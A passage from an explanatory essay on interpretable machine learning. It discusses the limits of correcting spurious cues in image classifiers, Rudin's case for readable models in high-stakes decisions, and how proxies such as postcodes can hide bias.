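The user can measure the loss on their own images but cannot measure the gain, because they have no images with the cue. They therefore have to guess the margin in the last step, for which Linhardt and colleagues suggest 1 to 5 percent.

The approved images must also be free of the cue. The researchers knew the cues and, in several tests, removed the affected images by hand. If the user overlooks a cue in the approved images, the method preserves it as part of a valid strategy. The same would happen with information spread over nearly every image, like the signs of race in X-rays. The method can therefore deal with some biases that stayed hidden because their cue was absent from the approved images, but not with those whose cue people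 saw and failed to recognise.

### Readable models from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding much of this work by using readable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do great harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. It predicts that this rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions, partly because it is very hard to prove that no such model exists.

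Experience with repairs supports her argument in cases where readable models work well. When Wang and colleagues edited the pneumonia model, which was at least as accurate as random forests, they could see which predictions changed and for whom. The method for correcting hidden cues had side effects on people in hats that showed up only on new images.

The usual objection is that this is hard for images and language. Each feature in the pneumonia records meant something to a doctor. A small image of 128 by 128 has 16,384 pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how the brightness of one pixel affects the diagnosis. Rudin thinks readable models could replace black boxes in some computer vision tasks too. Concept bottleneck models are one attempt at this, but they depend on a labelled list of concepts. For open-ended work with language, no readable model performs nearly as well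 as current language models. An employer could use a language model only to extract qualifications from résumés and leave the decision to a readable model, but the extraction could be biased.

Schramowski and colleagues present their method as an addition to Rudin's advice, for people who do use deep networks. Both their method and a readable model still require an expert to notice the wrong reason. A lender can read every term of a model that uses postcodes and still not realise that the postcodes stand in for ethnicity.
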